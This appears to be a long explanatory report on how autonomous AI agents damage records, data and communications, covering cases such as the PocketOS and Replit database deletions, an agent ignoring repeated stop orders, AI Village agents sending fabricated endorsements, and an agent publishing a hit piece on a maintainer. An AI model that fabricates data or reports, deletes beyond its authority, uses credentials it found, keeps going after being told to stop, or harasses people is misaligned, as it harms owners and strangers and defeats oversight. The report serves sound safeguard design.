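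An agent can also misreport a value that a tool did return. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a tool gave 492 as the answer to a math problem. The right answer was 491, and the model said the tool had returned 491. Anthropic's analysis suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question and used that instead of the tool's result. The substituted value was correct in this test, but in a customer database the same behavior could replace a customer's new address with the old one the agent expected.

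An invented entry in a record can lead to further errors. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a healthy National Health Service patient in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. Around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis, an AI tool called Annie had summarised a document for his file. The summary left out the tonsillitis and listed diabetes and probable angina, along with drugs and doses. It also gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

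Annie drafts summaries for a person to review, so it has much less freedom than an agent. According to an NHS representative, the reviewer noticed the mistake, became distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The patient and a nurse found the false entry only after the letter arrived, when they looked through his records. Such discoveries by patients may be common, as The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England that patients are often the ones who notice errors by tools that transcribe consultations.

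There is less public evidence of autonomous agents putting invented values into live business records. *I Watched an AI Agent Fabricate $47,000 in Expenses Before Anyone Noticed* (Ugochukwu, 2026) reports that an agent made up 340 expense entries when it couldn't read receipts. The article does not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the story.

### Placeholders taken for facts

Agents sometimes invent a value as a reasonable placeholder, such as a fake customer email address to test a form. A programmer who does this may remember to replace it, but an agent's only reminder may be a note in its context or memory file. When that text is compacted into a shorter summary, the summary can keep the address but omit that it was made up.

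OpenAI's o3 model often invented placeholder data and later treated it as real, according to AI Village, a project that runs agents from several companies on shared goals. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, written in late 2025, describes two cases in which o3 started with an empty memory. When asked to open a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and proposed an account name and password it had made up. When asked to create a personal website, it invented a person named Alex Doe as its subject. AI Village then compared how often different models treated invented data as real, and called it a habit that none of the other agents had.

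OpenAI has since replaced o3 with later models, so the finding is weak evidence of how often current agents make this mistake. But current agents still work from shortened notes, and o3's placeholders were hard to recognise later because they were unusually plausible. An agent that has to fill a gap should use an obvious placeholder, such as "UNKNOWN", and the database should block anything from being sent to that value.

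### Memory files that only grow

In Case Study 5 of *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira separately asked two agents she did not own, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent started a file for her and added to it with every exchange. Shapira then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. After about ten, the agents' owner confirmed that the mail server could take no more. The agents had not told him about the storage they were using.

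The mail failure is weak evidence about agents. Ten attachments total only about 100 MB, and a stranger could fill a mailbox that small whether or not an agent was reading the mail. The memory files are stronger evidence, because one request from a non-owner set the owner's machine to store more and more text with no end date.

Even so, the files would have taken a long time to fill the disk. If each exchange added 10 KB of text, 20 GB would hold two million exchanges. The agent's context would fill much sooner. At roughly four characters per token, 10 KB is about 2,500 tokens, so reading about 80 exchanges would fill a 200,000-token context. An agent can postpone this problem by searching the file instead of reading all of it, but useful notes still become harder to find among the old ones.

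### Accounts and jobs that outlive the task

The scheduled job that Flux created to check for Ash's messages had no end date. A forgotten job that runs every 30 minutes and uses 5,000 tokens each time would use about 88 million tokens in a year. By then the agent may have no record of why it created the job, and the owner may never have known about it.

A forgotten account adds a security risk because its password still works for anyone who obtains it. An agent with several accounts is also hard to stop by closing one of them. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent, built with Claude and OpenClaw, that began editing Wikipedia in March 2026 and created several articles, although the site prohibits AI-generated new articles. Volunteers who check every new article recognised the writing as AI-generated, and an editor blocked the account. The agent later used its Wikipedia talk page,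 which blocked users can normally still edit, to complain about its treatment. After editors closed that too, it continued complaining on a personal blog and on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An owner who wants to shut down an agent completely needs a list of every account it can use.

### Tracing and reversing what an agent creates

An owner first needs a label on each new record showing which agent created it, in which run and in response to what request. The harness or database should write the label, because the model may leave it out. TomWikiAssist added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account, but only after the volunteers had flagged its work. Each of the kitchen-equipment firm's agents would also need its own credential, because they currently share one and the database's log can't show which agent created a record.

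Labels also help distinguish a model's mistake from a fault in the software around it. On 22 October 2025, the customer-service company Zendesk had problems for almost four hours while introducing a new feature. Zendesk writes in *Service Incident October 22 2025 Multiple pods Issues with AI Agent tickets* (2025) that some customers received duplicate tickets, and others reported AI-agent tickets even though they had not set up an AI agent. The fault was in the rollout, so changing a model's instructions would not have fixed it.

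New entries can also wait in a holding area, where other programs cannot act on them until they pass a check. At the firm, a new customer would receive no invoices or emails until the entry was released. Software could release most entries automatically after checking that the address exists and belongs to no current customer, and send the rest to a person. For smaller jobs, the agent can list what it will create before it starts. Byron Patrick, a product manager at the accounting-software company Karbon, adopted this rule after he asked an assistant to organise his thoughts and it also created a shared document and drafted a Slack message to his team.

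Human review can fail if the reviewer's screen is badly designed. In the NHS case, the uncorrected draft could still be saved after the reviewer spotted the mistake. A better system would have discarded that draft as soon as the reviewer started correcting it. Review can also take a lot of time. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* (July 2026), the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 per cent of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt at an accounting task. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer would have to correct much of any work of that quality.

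Quotas limit how many records, jobs or accounts an agent can create in one run, and how much storage it can use for each person who writes to it. They stop an agent that creates 10,000 customers overnight, but they miss small errors in a large job. A quota set 10 per cent above an expected 50,000 records would not catch 1,020 duplicates. Comparing the number of new records with the number of customers the agent was supposed to add would reveal them.

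Expiry dates suit jobs and accounts better than customer records. If every job an agent creates ends after 30 days unless the owner renews it, a forgotten job runs for a month at most. The harness should warn the owner before a job expires, or a useful one may stop without anyone noticing.

If each record the agent creates has a run number, the owner can remove everything from one faulty run without touching the rest, whereas restoring a backup would also erase whatever staff had entered since. But removing a run's records can break later ones that refer to them, such as an order linked to a duplicate customer record. Staff may also have corrected some of the entries by hand. So it is safer to hide the records first and delete them only after someone has checked what depends on them.

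## Deleted and overwritten data

Suppose the owner of the kitchen-equipment firm notices duplicate customers and asks the lead agent to clean up the list, without specifying what to remove. The database agent finds two tables, `customers` and `customers_new`, and guesses that the second is an old test copy, although staff have used it as the live list for a month. Merging duplicates only requires permission to change single rows, but the shared administrator credential also lets the agent delete whole tables. The agent deletes `customers_new`, and the database doesn't require confirmation. The agent also deletes the nightly backups, which are on the same server, because they look like old files.

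The owner could have prevented the deletion by naming the duplicates, or the agent could have prevented it by checking when somebody last used the table. Three other safeguards work even when the agent guesses wrong. A narrower credential would have blocked the deletion, a confirmation that only a person can give would have paused it, and a backup on another system would have let the firm reverse it.

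An agent can also destroy data without using a delete command. If it moves twenty invoices one at a time to a folder that doesn't exist, some systems instead rename each file to the folder's name. Each invoice then overwrites the one before, and only the last remains.

### The token in an unrelated file

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage area at the cloud host Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent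 a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway commands.

The volume held the live production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway stored in the same volume. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

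Crane and Railway give different accounts of the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea it could delete a volume. He wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it gives unlimited access. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, the widest option. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens had not made the right choice obvious.

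Crane's claim is too strong, since narrower tokens existed. A token limited to staging would have stopped this agent. But those limits control where a token works, and Crane needed one that could change domains but not delete anything. Abdelwahab mentions permissions this specific only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. If the domains belonged to the production environment, as seems likely, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the database.

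The accounts of the loss differ mainly because Crane wrote his a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for all customers, even those who have not set up their own. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about three days but did not lose it permanently. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated the day of the recovery but still reports significant data loss.

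An agent that can read a file containing a token has whatever access the token gives, whether or not anyone meant to give it. When critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. A sandbox that hid unrelated files or blocked requests to Railway would have prevented the deletion, whatever the token allowed.

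PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. The rule the agent later quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A request to Railway's API is not a git command, so an agent could have followed the rule and still deleted the volume.

### A code freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit builds and hosts software from plain-language requests. The customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was building an app and posting about it daily. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable".

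The agent had no test copy of the live database to work on instead. According to a later Replit announcement listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data.

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces messages in which Replit's agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without asking and had destroyed records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. In many projects, this command changes the database structure to match the code and can remove tables, but a filter for the word "delete" would have missed it.

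The freeze was a written instruction that no technical control enforced. Lemkin wrote that apps like Replit offered "no way to enforce a code freeze", in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Vibe coding means having AI write software from plain descriptions. He said the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. Replit could have enforced the freeze by giving the agent read-only database credentials until Lemkin lifted it.

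The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Replit had already stated in its documentation, quoted by The Stack, that a rollback included "any database changes". Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. It is therefore at least as likely that the agent was mistaken as that it was lying, although Lemkin described it as lying.

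Lemkin's complaints about invented data are separate from the deletion. On 17 July, before he reported the deletion, he wrote that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data", according to TechTarget. In a later video, he said it had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. LatestLY mentions these fake records alongside the deletion, which makes them look like an attempt to hide it, but The Register lists them among the agent's other errors.

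Masad's team began separating development databases from production ones after the incident, and Replit now says in its documentation that the two run on different infrastructure. The separation protects live data while the agent experiments. Publishing a change to the production database can still cause data loss, and Replit advises users there to plan such changes carefully.

### Orders to stop

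Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email, had asked it only to suggest what to archive or delete. That required only read access. If her email credential had been read-only, the agent could not have deleted anything, even after losing her instruction to wait.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his blog a screenshot of the agent's responses to Yue. A comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option", which was to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for messages on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it kept issuing commands. She ran to her computer and killed the processes. By then, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. They may have been recoverable, since archived mail stays in the account and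 Gmail, which the commands were searching, normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

Yue's explanation that compaction removed her instruction to wait is plausible. The same routine had worked for weeks on her test inbox, and the compaction summary may have kept the task of sorting the mail, including the keep list, but omitted the instruction to wait.

But compaction of older messages doesn't explain why the agent kept going after her new orders to stop. Either the harness didn't pass those orders to the model while it was working, or the model received them and continued anyway. A log of the model's context at each step would show which happened, and the compaction summary would show whether the first instruction was kept.

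### Approval from the wrong person

An agent that asks for approval before a destructive action can still do damage if it asks the wrong person. In the first case study in *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira, who was not the owner of the agent Ash, emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep this secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email.

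Someone other than its owner asked the AI agent Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email because nobody had finished setting one up. It suggested partial remedies, but she kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then deleted its local email setup, which had taken hours to install, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner, Chris Wendler, found the email still in the account on Proton's website and had to reinstall the email software by hand.

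Both approvals came from the person who wanted the deletion, and she had no authority over the account. If the harness had sent the request to Wendler, he could have refused it or deleted the one message himself. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could also have suggested changing the password, which would have made the email harmless.

After the reset, Ash could no longer open the mailbox, so it could not check the result itself. The next day, Wendler asked Ash to post about what had happened, and Ash published an account on Moltbook that included the line "Nuclear options work". Another agent reading the post could have learned a method that had failed.

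### Backups and soft deletion

A system with soft deletion hides deleted data but keeps it for a fixed time so that someone can restore it. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours if a customer deleted them through its website, but the API request that the PocketOS agent used bypassed this delay. Railway has since applied the delay to the API and now postpones the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

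A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion would have been long enough for Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, but it would be too short for the kitchen-equipment firm. If an agent deletes the customer list at 2 a.m. on Saturday and the owner doesn't check it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the system will have erased the data seven hours earlier. The delay should be longer than the longest period when nobody is likely to look, including holidays. The agent must also not have permission to empty the bin.

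Keeping deleted volumes doesn't help when a command destroys data inside a volume that still exists. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The command in the title removes a group of tables and whatever depends on them. A reply called these "two very different scenarios" because PocketOS had lost an entire volume, which Railway's snapshots protect against. Replit's agent also destroyed data from inside the database, so the PocketOS recovery offers other owners limited reassurance.

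Overwritten data can be harder to recover than deleted data because nothing appears to be missing. Suppose the firm keeps seven nightly backups, and the database agent copies the wrong column into every customer's address. The number of customers stays the same, and if the owner discovers the mistake nine days later, all seven backups contain the wrong addresses. The firm could also keep monthly copies for a year, but the newest good one might be almost a month old. A database that stores earlier versions of each row would let the firm restore the addresses without undoing other changes.

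A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't change it. A separate service could copy the database each night to storage that none of the agents can open. The firm should also restore a copy from time to time to check that it works.

Some deletions have to be permanent, for example when a customer asks a company to erase personal data. Soft deletion keeps the data, so permanent erasure should be a separate operation that a person approves.

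### Errors that people also make

These can fairly be called ordinary administration errors. Lemkin wrote that the first rule his chief technology officer taught him, in 2005, was never to touch the production database. Railway's website had confirmations and a way to undo deletions, but its API treated the PocketOS request as it would have treated one from an automated deployment script. A tired engineer with the same token could also have deleted the volume in nine seconds.

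The objection is right about access controls and backups. Narrower tokens and separate backups protect data from people as well as agents, and companies needed both long before they had agents. These incidents therefore do not show that agents need entirely new kinds of protection.

They do suggest that agents make some old errors more likely or harder to contain. Abdelwahab argues that a person running a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, but agents tend to keep going. However, people also hide their mistakes or make them worse while trying to fix them. Abdelwahab gives no figures, and Railway has an interest in blaming the agent.

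The incidents support a narrower version of his argument. When the PocketOS agent encountered a mismatched credential, it did not report the problem, as a new employee probably would have, but found another credential and used it on a volume it had not identified. None of the four agents got its owner's approval before the destructive step. However, these are incidents that people chose to publicise, and cases where an agent stops to ask a sensible question are rarely reported.

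Speed mattered more in Yue's inbox than at PocketOS. A person sorting hundreds of emails by hand would have been slow enough for her to interrupt, but the agent worked through them while she was still typing orders to stop. A limit such as twenty deletions an hour would have given her time to reach her computer and would rarely inconvenience a person.

False reports from an agent make recovery harder. Replit's agent said that recoverable data was gone, and the engineer Jack Vanlightly notes that Lemkin got it back because he ignored the agent's advice. Ash said that an email was gone when it was still there. A human administrator can make the same mistakes but usually knows whether they checked, while an agent can state an unchecked guess as confidently as a verified result. After a deletion, an owner should check the database, the backups and the host's recovery options directly before accepting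 the agent's account of what survives.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle" it was given. He published the reply as a confession, with "the agent on the record, in writing". Such a reply is new text that the model produces in response to a question, though readers may take it as testimony. The model can draw on the conversation and the record of its tool calls, but it has no reliable way to examine the computation that led it to choose one action over another.

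An agent can also take its answer from the question. Yue asked her agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval, and restated the instruction in the question. The agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It could have written this whether the instruction had been in its context all along or compaction had removed it and the agent had only read it in her question. The reply therefore can't confirm or refute her diagnosis.

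Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked in response to empty queries, Fortune (2025) reported. When Lemkin asked it to score the severity of its actions, it gave them 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. People often explain their mistakes by saying they panicked, and the model was trained on many such explanations. Masad instead pointed to the shared database and the missing documents, both of which his engineers could check and fix. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, which was a much easier question than why it had acted that way.

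An agent's confession can still suggest what to check in its logs. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before the deletion, and its record of tool calls would show whether that was true. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The logs could support that claim only if the agent had written down the guess before it sent the deletion request.

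Repeating the episode would give better evidence about its causes. An engineer could restore the agent's context from just before the deletion, connect it to a disposable copy of the system, and run it fifty times. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in twelve of those runs, but in only one of fifty more runs where the volume's name includes "production". The missing label then probably contributed to the deletion, even if the agent gave a different explanation. The same method could test a proposed safety rule before anyone relied on it.

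Yue's agent promised that the deletion would not happen again and saved a "hard rule" to its memory that it must show a plan and get approval first. This rule was another written instruction, and the agent had already failed to follow one. Removing its permission to trash email would have been safer.

Investigators also need the agent's logs to survive the incident. The headline of the unconfirmed report about the Codex agent that spent $78,000 in July 2026 says the agent also deleted logs. An owner can guard against this by having the harness send each tool call, as it happens, to storage the agent cannot change.

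## Unsolicited messages and false or harmful text

Suppose the owner of the kitchen-equipment firm tells the agents to find more customers. The email agent writes to a restaurant that has never dealt with the firm or agreed to hear from it, falsely claims that the city's health inspectors recommend the firm's ovens, and offers 30 per cent off the first order without the owner's approval.

A message can have any one of these faults without the others. A polite, accurate email can still annoy a stranger, and a customer may welcome a delivery notice that gives the wrong day. An agent needs authority to publish information as well as to make promises, so posting a customer's unpaid balance on the firm's website without permission is a fault even if the figure is correct. The faults also need different checks, because software that looks for false claims won't detect that the recipient never asked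 for the email, and a list of permitted recipients won't stop an invented recommendation.

### Why open goals lead to mass email

AI Village gives each of its agents a computer, internet access, a Google account and a broad goal. In autumn 2025 the goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. An agent can't see from its computer whether poverty is falling. It can write software that might help, but then it needs people to use the software, and email is the easiest way to reach them. Each email also gives the agent a definite result, in the form of a "Message sent" notice and another item in the Sent folder. Sending an email takes the agent almost no effort, but every recipient has to spend time reading it.

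At Christmas the organisers set a goal with a better measure of success. They asked for as many acts of kindness as possible, but said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's page on that goal, reports that the agents instead developed a procedure called "Law M" for proving that an email had gone out, and kept detailed spreadsheets of what they had sent. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts. The page mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs.

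An instruction to "find more customers" could have the same effect at the kitchen-equipment firm, because the agents can always email one more restaurant. If the owner instead asked them to answer everyone who enquires about an oven, the number of enquiries would limit the number of emails.

### From a rejection to "deploying globally"

While working on a goal about poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool to check which benefits a person could claim, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. For their next goal, they built a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Over two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false statements. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

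AI Village reports that one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had at least engaged with the email, and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and it called this social proof.

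The agents exaggerated this claim over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It also told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, although an AI Village agent had done that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood its own rejection, but it later described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

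Opus 4.1 had the information it needed to get this right, since its memory notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim. AI Village found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' written reasoning, and suggests that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The puzzle-game emails suggest a simpler explanation. Promotional emails usually mention satisfied users, and the agents may have invented some for the same reason that an agent fills an empty telephone field with a made-up number. No agent had passed on a misleading claim about the game, yet Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed it, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it in class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and player numbers. Before writing the numbers, it reasoned, "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

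Most of the agents described the game accurately at first, but their emails became inaccurate after the first five to ten. AI Village does not explain the delay. Each agent may have modeled new emails on its earlier ones, so that one exaggeration led to another. If so, writing every email in a fresh context from the same list of facts would reduce the inaccuracies, though nobody seems to have tested this on these agents.

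Not all models behaved this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, while GPT-5 sent seven that included made-up endorsements. Those numbers are too small to rank the models, all of which are now old. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the project's agents had become more truthful and better at finding real addresses by the end of that year.

### The Christmas emails

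Ten agents began working on the kindness goal on 22 December 2025. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 thanked eleven software developers and Haiku 4.5 sent 24 emails. On Christmas Day, Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the standard way computers encode text. Willison reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change he had made on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. This displays the author's email address even if their profile hides it. The agent reported sending the email six minutes after it reported having the address.

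In the autumn, most of the agents' emails did not reach strangers because the agents had invented the addresses. By December the agents were checking addresses, so their messages arrived and the unwanted contact got worse.

Pike posted the email with a reply saying he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. He objected to receiving thanks from a machine and to the cost of the AI industry, but did not dispute any of the email's facts. Dan Abramov, another programmer, told the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied, "Stop."

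On 26 December, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The rule covered only email, and the agents began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead. Within 40 minutes he had to forbid comments and proposed code changes on GitHub as well.

Accounts differ on how many emails the agents sent that week. AI Digest reported "hundreds" in its headline, but the summary below it, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies, gives totals of 118 acts by Christmas Eve and 157 by Christmas Day. Some of those acts were not emails, since the agents also gave technical support and answered viewers' requests. The logs that Willison recovered show 59 messages in Opus 4.5's Sent folder after the email to Pike, possibly including some from earlier goals. The agents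 therefore sent at least several dozen emails and probably more than 100, but the published counts do not support "hundreds".

Willison quotes AI Village's post as saying that the agents "sent" about 300 emails in the autumn, but the post now says they "attempted to send" them.

### Whether a person should review messages to strangers

Willison argues that AI Village's real fault was letting its agents email strangers "without any human review". He thinks it drew the wrong lesson from the autumn emails by concentrating on their errors, since agents will obviously make mistakes. In his view, only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also criticises the signature "Claude Opus 4.5" because it led some readers to blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Naming the agent's owner in the message would at least tell recipients whom to complain to.

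Binksmith replied that the project studies how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that they need real accounts for this. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that the organisers should probably have changed the instructions during the poverty goal. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* also quotes him as saying that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

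In his reply, he explains why the agents needed accounts, but not why their emails had to be sent without human review. Researchers can learn as much about an agent from a draft held for approval as from a sent email, and would lose only the stranger's reaction. The agents' tally grew by about 40 acts a day, so a reviewer who spent a minute on each would have needed 40 minutes a day.

Reviewing the agents' messages would not have ruled out the project's more useful work. The agents had to contact new people to recruit 39 participants for an experiment they had designed. Tekofsky writes that the organisers stepped in while they did this, to keep the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. So the organisers could supervise what the agents told people when they chose to.

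Willison's principle is still too broad if it covers every email. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* goes further and calls email "almost certainly spam" if nobody has made a human-level decision to send it. But the kitchen-equipment firm's software confirms deliveries without anyone deciding to send each message, and these messages aren't spam because customers expect and want them. A firm can let agents send routine messages to people who expect them and require a person's approval before an agent contacts anyone new.

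### Promises the owner did not approve

SaaStr, the software community run by Jason Lemkin, uses more than 20 AI agents for sales and other work. Late in 2025, one of its sales agents set up an A/B test, which sends two versions of a message to different people to see which works better. The second version offered free tickets to SaaStr's 2026 conference, which nobody had approved. SaaStr writes that it caught the mistake fairly quickly, that the agent's supplier did not catch it, and that the tickets cost SaaStr more than $2,000.

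An A/B test is a poor way to evaluate such an offer. If the test counts replies or registrations, free tickets will almost certainly outperform paid ones, and a sales agent that follows the results would then send the unauthorised offer to more people. The agent's target metric has to include the cost of the offer, or the software has to restrict which offers the agent can make.

In the same week, another SaaStr agent invited people to the company's London event of 1 and 2 December after it had taken place. The dates had been correct when the agent received them. SaaStr recommends fixed limits on what agents can offer and a separate check on dates. It has no plans to give up its agents, since it estimates that two or three people and the agents now do the work of more than twelve. It says it does not know whether the company or the supplier should pay for a promise that neither made.

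### Posts that name people

An agent can also publish information that it received for a private purpose. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that were told to introduce themselves to members of the lab by email. One of them, Ash, later posted on Discord and Moltbook a document about its first week of outreach, naming six researchers without asking them. Its owner's approval to contact these people did not give Ash their permission to publish their names.

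Shapira and colleagues call the post autonomous, although they also report that Ash's owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. If Ash was responding to that request, it had permission to post but still had to decide what to leave out. An owner who asks for a public summary should say whether the summary may name anyone.

One of the six, Alex, complained in the public Discord channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, which would have been a proportionate remedy. Alex, who was testing whether guilt could push the agent further, rejected the offer and kept asking for more. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and showed him what it had removed. At one point it offered to delete the whole memory file, then changed its answer. It then agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other users. After more than an hour, its owner told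 it to stay, and it agreed at once.

Ash also told Alex that "the record is gone", although the names were still in its current context. Another researcher noticed, and the false assurance gave Alex a new complaint. Deleting the names from memory also did not remove any copies that readers of the post might already have. The agent could have edited the post, said exactly what it had changed, and referred any further demands to its owner.

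### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a person who understands each contribution. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect "his little fiefdom". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent had searched for his personal information, looked through his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and presented invented details as fact.

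The agent had left out or misunderstood the reason for the rejection. Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners and spent longer describing it for them than he would have needed to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to use.

Nobody has established whether the agent's operator asked for the attack. GitHub records show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously, though he says the question remains open. The pattern suggests that no person was directing every step, but the activity would look the same if an operator had told the agent beforehand to retaliate against critics, or had sent it one message before it wrote the post.

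The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, according to a post by Shambaugh copied on Longterm Wiki. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator left it running for six days after the attack. The isolation protected the operator's private data from the agent's mistakes but didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish to the internet.

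The post also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. He did not count them, but his estimate suggests that many readers had not seen his explanation. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article about the case with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. It withdrew the article and admitted the error. MJ Rathbun had apologised by then, but readers of its first post would not necessarily see the apology.

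### Wrong advice on Meta's forum

In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, The Information reported, citing internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had mishandled user data. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

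The engineer needed only an analysis. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the agent should have shown its reply only to that engineer. The engineer might then have tested the advice, dropped it, or posted it unchanged, but the agent answered in public without giving the engineer that choice.

Meta's spokesperson pointed out that the agent only answered a question. A disclaimer identified it as a bot, the employee knew this, and further checks by the engineer who acted on the answer would have prevented the exposure. A person could have posted the same bad advice. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) also mentions reports that other security problems made the incident more serious, so the post was not the only cause.

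Even so, the case shows why listing an agent's own permissions isn't enough. As far as Meta has said, the agent could only read and post, but its advice reached an employee who could change access to sensitive systems. That employee's permissions determined how much harm the advice could do. The employee could tell from the disclaimer where the advice came from, but not that it was wrong.

### What content checks catch

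A content check is software that scans a message before the agent sends it. It may search for fixed patterns or use a second language model to judge the text. Patterns work well for information with a regular form, such as card numbers, passwords and bank details. A language model can recognise most insults and threats. Either method could stop the kitchen-equipment firm's email agent from sending a customer's bank details to another restaurant.

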